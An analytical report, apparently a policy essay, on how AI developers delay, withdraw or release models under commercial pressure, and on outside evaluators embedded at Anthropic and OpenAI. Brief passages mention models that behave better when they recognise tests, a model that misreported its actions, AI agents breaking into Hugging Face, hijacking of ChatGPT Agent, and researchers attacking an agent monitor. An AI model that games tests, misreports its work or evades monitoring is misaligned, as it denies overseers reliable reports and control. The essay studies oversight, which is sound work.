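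OpenAI may have had good grounds for releasing the model anyway. Failing to report an obstacle can be much less serious than reporting an action that never happened, and the earlier model also overstepped its authority. thezvi is more critical and argues that similar scores mean the developer is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. His objection is strongest for a model that can recognise tests, since it may behave better in them than in real use. Evidence from real use then matters more, provided that the monitoring still works.

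### Anthropic's postponed models

Delaying a release can cause harm when the new system is safer than the one it would replace. In the health agency's user study, 5% of parents drew up a wrong dose with the current chatbot and 2.5% with the new one. If those rates held across 20,000 conversations a week, a six-week delay would lead to 3,000 more wrong doses. The agency should delay only if the six weeks will produce a test or a repair that could change its decision.

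Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a model's risk depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes.

The reports of these measures conflict. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that Anthropic postponed a model's release by six weeks. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, says the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first phase of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* agrees and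 treats the postponed releases as a separate decision. Johnson's quotation from Amodei supports this second account, because it ties the release of new models to an improvement in the misuse classifiers and doesn't mention a number of weeks.

Anthropic therefore made three decisions, for different reasons.

| Decision | Reason Anthropic gave | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | The misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
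| Limit employees' use of one frontier model | Testing was continuing, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Not stated in the reports |
| Start pretraining the next model six weeks late | A higher standard of safety, with no specific incident behind it | In January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |

Only the first decision follows directly from a test result. A weak classifier is a reason to keep a model from the public, but not to stop training the next one. The delay in training is a precaution, and Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computer systems that protect its model weights from theft.

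Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly but gave no figure. He also described six weeks as substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so it is no help in estimating the cost.

Johnson's report doesn't name the postponed models or the standard that the classifiers failed to meet. A condition such as "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" lets the company decide how much improvement is enough. A stricter condition would state what share of harmful requests the classifiers must catch, what share of harmless requests they may block, and who will test them by trying to get past them.

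Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones. A fixed wait ensures that deadlines can't eliminate this stage. The faults it reveals depend on what people do in that time, and it won't reveal a fault that takes a month to appear.

### Problems found after launch

By the time a provider considers withdrawing a system, some users have already encountered the fault and others have come to rely on the product. Two cases, a year apart, show how much the decision depends on the kind of fault.

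In July 2025, after an update and an effort to make it "less politically correct", the chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, temporarily took it offline, deleted some of the posts and changed its system prompt, according to PhoneArena. The company apologised and said it had found the root cause. PhoneArena did not report whether xAI had tested the update for hateful replies before releasing it.

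Claude Fable 5 was released and suspended in June 2026. On the seventh day of the suspension, thezvi estimated in *AI #173* that the chance of it ending by 1 July was slightly below 50%. Customers who had built the model into their work therefore had to plan without a reliable return date.

Grok's failures were public, so readers saw them at once. People could tell the posts were unacceptable without a statistical test, and changing Grok's instructions was a quick first repair. The problem with Fable 5 was in the classifiers meant to stop people from using it for attacks. Someone who gets past a classifier has no reason to report it, and the skill used to fix a flaw in a program can also help someone exploit it.

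thezvi argued that nobody could draw such a fine line between attack and defence. In his view, Anthropic could either stop trying to block similar requests or take away much of Fable's ability to code. The later changes to Fable's classifiers fit his argument only in part. Programmers did pay for the extra protection with more false alarms when the model returned. But if Anthropic is right that it later cut the number of blocks without weakening the safeguards, the line was difficult to draw but not impossible.

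A provider can make withdrawal less disruptive by preparing for it. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it still had an earlier version. The health agency should keep its old version ready at least until the staged release ends, and rehearse switching back to it on a quiet day. If both versions have the fault, the agency needs a simpler replacement for the chatbot, such as a page with the official dosing table and a pharmacist's phone number.

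The switch does not correct answers that people have already received. A parent who got a wrong dose at noon may give it again at bedtime. The agency has to work out which conversations the fault affected and try to reach those parents the same day. It can do this only if it decided before launch what to record and how to contact them.

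## Whether commercial pressure changes the conclusions

Every delay, limit and withdrawal has a downside for somebody. Suppose the minister who funds the health agency has announced that the new chatbot will launch on 1 March, and in late February nobody has tested it in Polish. A company facing a similar deadline may have promised the date to investors, or may know that a rival will launch in April. The people who run the tests and read the results also know the date, and knowing it can affect their work in several ways.

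### Four points at which pressure can act

Commercial pressure can cut testing short, bias the interpretation of the results, lead a company to override them, or change the rules that connect results to decisions. Each of these leaves different evidence, and an investigator would have to rule out an innocent explanation for it.

| Where pressure acts | What happens | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation |
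|---|---|---|---|
| Time and scope of testing | The team tests for less time, or leaves out a topic or a group of users | The original test plan, next to a list of what the team ran before launch | Automated tests did the same work faster |
| Reading of results | Graders or managers explain failures away | Drafts of the report, and a second grading by people with no stake in the launch | The first reading was wrong |
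| Decision | Leaders accept that the risk exists and release anyway | The written advice, the decision and the reasons for it | The benefit to users outweighs the remaining risk |
| Rules | The organisation lowers the bar or drops a duty | Dated versions of the rules, and what the organisation knew about its next model when it changed them | Experience showed that the old rule was badly designed |

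Cuts to testing are easy to overlook because nobody has to falsify any results. Suppose the agency planned 3,000 test conversations but has time for only 1,000, and the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000. The shorter test raises the chance of missing the fault entirely from 5% to 37%. If that happens, the report can still truthfully state that testers found no wrong doses.

A deadline can also affect how honest people read results. Suppose graders read 2,000 replies, of which 15 are clearly dangerous and 40 are borderline, and the agency will release the chatbot if no more than 2% fail. If the graders count every borderline reply as a failure, the total is 55 and the chatbot fails. If they excuse 15 of the borderline replies, the total is 40 and it passes. The agency could check whether the deadline influenced the grading by giving the same replies to graders who don't know the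 launch date.

Commercial pressure on a decision is easier to trace if the organisation keeps the testers' written advice, since anyone with access can compare it with the decision. But overruling testers isn't always wrong, because they advise on risk, and whoever decides must also consider the people the product would help.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about this pressure comes from interviews with testers and ethics staff, so it matters who agreed to talk.

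Ren and colleagues found their 17 participants in China through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and through referrals from earlier interviewees. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, two for outside testing firms and two on government projects, and five were university researchers. Someone in a first job can report what a manager said, but may not know whether the remark was unusual or what the manager did afterwards. The study includes one product manager and no senior executives who could give management's side.

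Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 professionals, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants did not want to be recorded. The interviews mostly concern fairness in older kinds of AI system, so they are better evidence about how companies treat internal critics than about chatbot testing today.

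*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In this review, "responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development.

That doesn't mean three-quarters of companies neglect safety. Many of the studies asked practitioners about the obstacles they faced, and people whose job is to raise problems remember the times nobody listened. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so the evidence that deadlines cause poor testing is mainly what participants believe. Still, many research teams reported the same complaint over six years, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has little to gain from exaggerating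 it.

The review also found improvement. Before about 2022, testing for unfairness often depended on one motivated employee or began after a public scandal. In studies from 2023 onwards, many practitioners described established procedures and specialised jobs. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Some of what Ali and colleagues heard may therefore be less common now. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the Chinese interviews are a useful addition.

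### Less time and narrower tests

In Ren and colleagues' study, eleven participants said that red teaming came after engineers had built the software, and four said that it came just before public release. At that stage, a finding about the basic design threatens both the schedule and the product. The researchers describe red teaming this late as a final check, which lets testers report small faults but makes reports of large ones unwelcome.

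Product teams also often consulted the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study after training a model and shortly before release, when there was little time to change anything. One participant said teams were friendly but told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Leaders had set those launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Participants had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could still change the product's direction.

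Some teams may not have known whom to consult. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from personal contacts can't show how common this is, but they suggest that poor communication, as well as deadlines, can narrow testing.

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often had to work within timetables and budgets set by product teams. Some could check a system for bias only superficially, although they knew how to do more. Start-ups had even less capacity for this work because many were struggling to survive. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on a red-teaming tool, notes that industry red teaming competes for time and attention within release cycles.

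Staffing also limits the scope of a test. In one Chinese government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, the group that defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders saw security mainly as avoiding mistakes while keeping up user traffic. The researchers argue that such companies prioritize improving their models over safety testing when they allocate scarce computing power. But the government project had no sales to protect, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation for small red teams.

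A clean result is less informative when the team is small or the test is short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss faults, and that the number of rounds of attack can significantly change what they find. A manager who cuts a round may therefore leave faults undiscovered.

Companies can also change testing capacity by reorganising. The reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team, which the company denies, is a possible example. According to Constantin, the company described its reorganisation as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, but Constantin worries that no single team has a complete view any more.

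Ali and colleagues give a reason to take that worry seriously. Their participants relied on personal relationships to get anything changed, and frequent reorganisations destroyed those relationships. One intern had three managers in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. At OpenAI, however, nobody appears to have lost a job, and safety results could still stop a launch under the new structure. About two months later, Jain was explaining why the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

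The evidence for pressure is strongest at this first point, because studies in different countries and industries describe the same late, hurried testing. None of them measured how many serious faults the missing tests would have found. A company that automates its tests may also need less time than before, so the length of a testing period is hard to interpret without a list of the tests the company ran.

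### How people read the results

Some organisations define failure as what a regulator would punish. At a Chinese social media company, a four-person team divided up a list of banned keywords and monitored a comment-writing bot to make sure it didn't use them. An expert who tested a government-built bot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any. A bot that encourages self-harm without using a listed term would pass. The testers may interpret their results honestly, but the results will still leave out most harms because of how the organisation defined failure.

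Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy", meaning that an organisation removes the worst cases instead of aiming for safety. Their interviews include a counterexample from a company building a therapy chatbot, where staff offered face-to-face support when a test user showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. They saw this as their duty because test users were helping them.

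Commercial interest can also change how leaders interpret a failure. A red-teamer from an outside firm described getting an AI weather service to produce false disaster reports, to which the testers had added entertaining details. The leaders who reviewed these reports first thought the stories might attract users on social media, and became angry only when the tests exposed a fault in the system's design. This is one person's memory of one project, but it is the study's clearest case of leaders first seeing a safety failure as a business opportunity.

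Research with users could have corrected such a reading, but few of the red-teamers used any. The same study describes a testing firm that surveyed older people and found that those who had received false information from an AI alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. Given that result, the weather company would have seen a false disaster warning as a way to lose customers as well as a safety fault.

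Many technology companies judge teams by a few central measures, such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern whose job was to show that slowing a product down would cost the company less than the harm it prevented. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this. A large company can measure a 1% fall in use within days, but may need years to connect its product to a rare injury. If it requires equally strong evidence for both, it will usually give the fall in use more weight than the safety result.

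Managers may also be sure that there are no problems to find. Academics had publicly criticised one part of a large company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, yet a director there told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that ethical problems rarely surfaced.

These accounts show that organisations can define harm narrowly and demand more proof of harm than of profit, but not that a deadline makes people misread a particular result. Testing that would require comparing how people with and without a stake in the launch read the same results, which neither interview study did. The GPT-4o update in April 2025 doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI trusted good numbers over its testers' unease, but this could have been commercial optimism or an honest overestimate of what the numbers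 measured.

### Decisions against the testers' advice

The most direct accounts of interference come from the two red-teamers in China who worked for outside testing firms. One said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win to avoid trouble later. The other tested the weather service. His team entered the system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it, and the defenders could not repair the fault because it lay in the system's architecture. He concluded that "they want the blue team to win" after leaders ordered his team to stop the attacks.

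Both men were describing paid work for clients. A testing firm that embarrasses a client may lose its next contract, which is a commercial motive, but a different one from a developer's wish to launch on time. Employees of a developer may face less of this pressure, or a different kind. The accounts show that managers tried to limit what testers found, but Ren and colleagues don't report whether either client released its product with the faults in it.

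An internal engineer told the researchers about a less one-sided conflict. Her company's app let people try on clothes and make-up virtually, and its early test results fell short of what Apple's App Store required. This put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the company needed better results to sell anything at all.

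Ethics staff elsewhere described a lack of authority more often than direct orders. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the employee's team if it got in the way of a launch. Another participant left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a release, with no protection if they resented it. The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One ignored suggestion in a career would count, so the figure is weak evidence of how often companies reject serious warnings.

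Court documents can reveal decisions that interviews can't. A filing in the New Mexico case against Meta alleges that the company's leadership rejected staff advice on limiting chatbots for minors. The LexisNexis headline about the filing names Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as the person who blocked the limits. If the allegation is accurate, staff had recognised the danger, and the failure was in leadership's decision to reject their advice.

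Meta contested the state's case, and a party to a lawsuit chooses the documents that help it. Judging the decision fairly would require the full advice, the alternatives the leaders considered and the reasons they gave. Even proof that the leaders rejected a restriction wouldn't establish a commercial motive, since they might have sincerely thought it too broad. The judge later ordered Meta to prevent sexualised exchanges with users under 18 in New Mexico. That order suggests that the concern attributed to the staff was sound, but it doesn't explain why anyone dismissed it.

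David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models before he resigned. In October 2026, he wrote that as the company hurries between launches, "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

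The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop its worst releases and still prepare the others too hastily. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days before Robinson's essay appeared, so at least one good example supports its reply. Robinson also objects to OpenAI's general method of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wants standards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power, which would slow releases even at a company with no competitors.

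The delays of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine product decisions. OpenAI gave up an announced launch, postponed an open-weight model twice and paused some training. Anthropic held back new models while it worked on its misuse classifiers.

The companies gave up less by making these decisions than they might have. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic could still sell the models it had already released. Most of the delays also came after July 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another public failure would have been unusually damaging. Pressure is harder to resist when a company has nothing else to sell and nobody is watching, and the public cases include no clear example of a company in that position.

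The evidence supports the claims that leaders sometimes discourage or overrule testers and that test results sometimes stop profitable releases, but it isn't enough to estimate how often either happens.

### Competition written into the rules

A company under pressure can also change the rule so that no decision breaks it. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

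The argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may achieve little, because its competitors continue, customers move to them, and the most advanced models come from companies that take fewer precautions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly suggested in November that Anthropic would not stand by alone while competitors passed it, according to Johnson. A promise that a company would break under pressure is also of little use, and replacing it with one the company intends to keep is at least more honest.

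The argument against the new condition is that it depends on whether a developer is significantly ahead of its rivals, which no safety test can measure. The same model, with the same dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, could require a pause in March but not in June because a rival had caught up. Only one developer can be significantly ahead at any time, and by Amodei's own account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so there may be long periods when the condition would apply to no one.

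The evidence of competitive pressure is unusually strong in this case because Anthropic wrote competition into the rule. But a weaker pledge doesn't prove that a weaker decision followed. To show that, a critic would have to identify a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one let through. Later in 2026, Anthropic still held back some models while it strengthened its safeguards. However, the policy now allows it to continue development without adequate safeguards when it has no significant lead.

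Amodei's answer to this problem is legislation. He wrote in his November essay that he was open to limits on computing power for AI research, but preferred rules that would block training and deployment until a developer has the right safeguards. He thinks such pauses reward companies for building safer technology. A rule that applied to every developer would also remove the main argument for the competitor condition, because no developer would fall behind its competitors by obeying it. In the meantime, he hopes Anthropic's example will put pressure on others through "market-like forces", as Johnson quotes him.

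OpenAI and Google DeepMind give competition a smaller role in their frameworks by letting decision-makers consider rivals' current models when they judge their own safeguards. This can be reasonable if a rival already offers the same dangerous help to everyone, because withholding it would protect few people. This allowance is easier to abuse if decision-makers don't have to name the rival model, show that it has the same ability, and record which safeguard the company relaxed as a result.

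The e-commerce engineer in Ren and colleagues' study described an informal rule of the same kind. She said regulators were unlikely to single out one company among many that broke the rules, so her company put its shareholders first. It would not be the least compliant company in AI safety, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". This works for one company, but if all its competitors adopt the same aim, each can lower its standards a little whenever the worst company does, and the whole industry gets less safe even though no company falls below the rank it aimed for.

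The events of 2026 show that a company can loosen its rules under competition and tighten them after a public failure. OpenAI, for example, tightened its monitoring requirements after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### When caution pays

Changes that make a product safer often make it more profitable too. When the health agency repaired its search step, the chatbot became both safer and more useful. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another often met product teams who feared that his recommendations would make their models less accurate, but he didn't find that they did. If the fear is mistaken, some of the conflict between testers and product teams is unnecessary.

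Deng and colleagues found four arguments that practitioners thought could persuade leaders to support their work: reducing the effort it takes, protecting long-term profit and reputation, meeting user demand, and complying with the law. For instance, explaining how a model reaches its answers won support inside some companies once customers asked for it. Legal requirements seem to have an especially lasting effect. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, which the review links to the strength of existing privacy law.

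Reputation is a less reliable motive because it depends on whether anyone will find out. Suppose a company would earn $2 million by launching six weeks early with a known fault, and would lose $20 million in customers and legal claims if the public learned of it. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1 million, so the early launch is profitable. At 20%, the expected loss is $4 million, so the company does better to wait, even though the fault would do users the same harm in both cases.

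Fear of bad publicity is one reason companies react quickly to some failures. Grok's antisemitic posts were public, and xAI took the chatbot offline. If a child becomes ill after a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the parent may never connect the illness with the chatbot, so fear of bad publicity gives the developer much less reason to prevent such errors.

The law can discourage testing as well as encourage it. Meta's internal red-team figures became evidence against the company in court. An executive who reads about that trial might fix problems earlier, or might produce fewer written figures, which would make the company look safer but leave it less able to find its faults.

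Some researchers also doubt that appealing to profit leads to real improvements. Several studies in the review describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. In health care, medical experts who worked with developers worried that launching products quickly and profitably conflicted with standards of patient care. If a safety team always justifies its work by its financial value, it will have no argument for fixing a harm that costs the company nothing.

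### What outsiders don't see

Outsiders learn about a small and unrepresentative share of safety decisions. Companies announce some of their delays, which make them look responsible. Lawsuits, leaks and resignations reveal some compromises. Outsiders usually don't hear about it when an engineer fixes a fault a month before launch or a manager persuades a tester to drop a finding.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote soon after leaving that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work was never published. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* summarises his account, which also describes a small team building OpenAI's coding agent in a seven-week sprint. He thought the company should publicise more of its safety work. If he is right about how little is published, the public record understates how many problems OpenAI fixes. The record may also understate how many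 problems the company allows into released products, because unpublished tests include those with bad results.

The interview studies have a similar problem, which could bias them in either direction. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk. But some of the people Ali and colleagues approached did not take part because of confidentiality agreements, and those with the most serious stories may have signed the strictest ones.

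The visible cases can reveal little about how often a company overrides its testers, as an invented example shows. Suppose two companies each have 100 serious findings in a year. Out of public view, the first fixes 70 and releases products with 20 unfixed, while the second fixes 40 and releases products with 50 unfixed. At each company, another five findings lead to announced delays, and five more become scandals when someone leaks that the company ignored them. The first company has overridden its testers 25 times and the second 55 times, but outsiders see five delays and five scandals at both.

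## Protecting test conclusions and checking them from outside

An outsider could tell those two companies apart by comparing what each company's testers advised with what the company released, but companies rarely let outsiders see that advice. Seven protections can make testers harder to overrule, or let more people find out when they are overruled.

| Protection | Pressure it counters | What it needs in order to work |
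|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line for testers | A product lead cuts tests or softens a report to meet a date | Someone outside the product team controls the testers' budget, pay and test plan |
| Review body that can block a release | Leaders release against advice | A veto, and evidence from people other than those it may overrule |
| Written reasons for overruling advice | Leaders later give reasons they didn't have at the time | A dated record, and a reader who doesn't work for the person who wrote it |
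| Outside evaluators before release | Hurried tests and generous readings of the results | Time, the version that users will get, and freedom to publish |
| Publication of results | The organisation quietly lowers its bar | Enough detail for others to check the claims |
| Protection for staff who report concerns | Managers punish bad news | Clear rules on what staff may say, and to whom |
| Legal duties | Competitors gain by doing less | A capable regulator, and penalties larger than the profit from a breach |

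### Inside the organisation

If the health agency's product lead writes the pharmacist's annual appraisal, the pharmacist may hesitate to say, a week before launch, that the chatbot is too reassuring. The agency can have the pharmacist report to its medical director instead. But testers who work apart from the engineers hear about changes later.

OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, works in the safety systems organisation, and the work informs release decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This makes the tests somewhat independent of a product lead, but not of the chief executive, who has the final say. The evidence in favour of separate reporting lines is mostly indirect and comes from cases where testers depended on the people they were testing, such as the Chinese testing firms whose managers wanted the defenders to win.

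A review body can stop leaders from ignoring its advice only if it has a veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but its public explanation doesn't show whether a review body insisted on this or management agreed from the start. Counting vetoes wouldn't show how well such a body works, because product teams that expect a refusal will hold back weak versions themselves. A body that has never blocked anything may therefore be very effective or useless. Its minutes would show more, because they would record what teams fixed or withdrew before the decision.

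Written reasons are the easiest protection to introduce. The agency's product lead might write, "We are releasing in English on 1 March without Polish tests. Polish speakers keep the old version until we have tested the new one." If Polish speakers have the untested version in April, anyone who reads the note can see that somebody broke the promise. Such records tend to matter more after a release than before it. They can also end up in court, as Meta's internal documents did in New Mexico, so an executive may prefer to overrule testers by telephone. The agency therefore needs a rule that nobody can release a version against the testers' advice without giving a written reason.

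### Outside evaluators before release

Companies have used outside testers for years, at first without committing to act on the results. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on GPT-4 and Claude, but according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, this was not an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, METR had no right to disclose its findings, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform release decisions.

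Later tests did lead to repairs. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half of their attempts gave them control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that these partnerships improved security. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the work improved a product people were already using and did not affect the launch.

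In summer 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

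These cases show outside evaluators changing safeguards, but not stopping a release. There may be too few qualified evaluators to stop releases routinely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. It added that, without technical standards, evaluators design their studies inconsistently. Two evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

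### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two organisations defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

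Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. By 30 November, Johnson was reporting that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". Either SecureBio and Accenture had moved up since October, or the later report grouped together arrangements that still differed.

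Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It says it is funded by donations, though AI companies have also given it access and tokens (units of model use). In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost one company's goodwill. Access would be harder to replace, because a company could end the research by withdrawing it.

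Accenture is in a more awkward position because the consultancy helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the models. Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of evaluation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. An evaluator can be honest despite such ties, but readers of its reports should know about them.

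Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because bank examiners have larger teams, rotating staff and practices that have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If a launch produced 400 internal documents about risk, and six people had time to study 60 of them chosen at random, they would have an 85% chance of missing any particular one. They would do much better if an employee told them where to look. METR's proposal that companies allow private interviews with staff may therefore help more than adding several evaluators.

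METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material that the public could not see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. This lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the evidence.

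### OpenAI's pledge and its November agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams, with three exceptions | Some internal resources, chosen to suit each assessment |
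| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | One agreed topic each, such as misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Publication | No company veto, and narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Terms differ. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI says that assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls well short of the pledge. The projects are short, with six people from Apollo working there for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasting six weeks. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether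 OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results inform model release decisions.

Apollo's terms would make some kinds of commercial pressure hard to report. Although OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a manager cut a week of tests to meet a launch date. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the original test plan, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

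The terms for publishing evaluators' reports were in dispute throughout the autumn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position. It said the account did not fit all of its discussions, though it keeps a right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts, but RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that it had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers involved said their main conclusions survived.

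The companies still choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism. Stan Ventures, summarising an earlier OpenAI post, reports that OpenAI paid assessors with money or subsidised computing and never tied payment to a favourable result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but a paid assessor may still hope for another contract. A stronger arrangement would have a regulator choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the company, so that the company could not respond to a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator next time.

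### Staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to speak frankly. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

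Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason verbally and without details. His posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

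The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the alleged breach. Either way, colleagues may become more cautious. If they don't know which conversation led to the three dismissals, it is safest for them to tell evaluators as little as possible. A company can reduce this fear by listing what staff may share with each evaluator, giving written reasons for any dismissal, and letting someone outside the employee's chain of command review the decision. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help here only if it covered employees who talk to outside evaluators as well as those who go to regulators.

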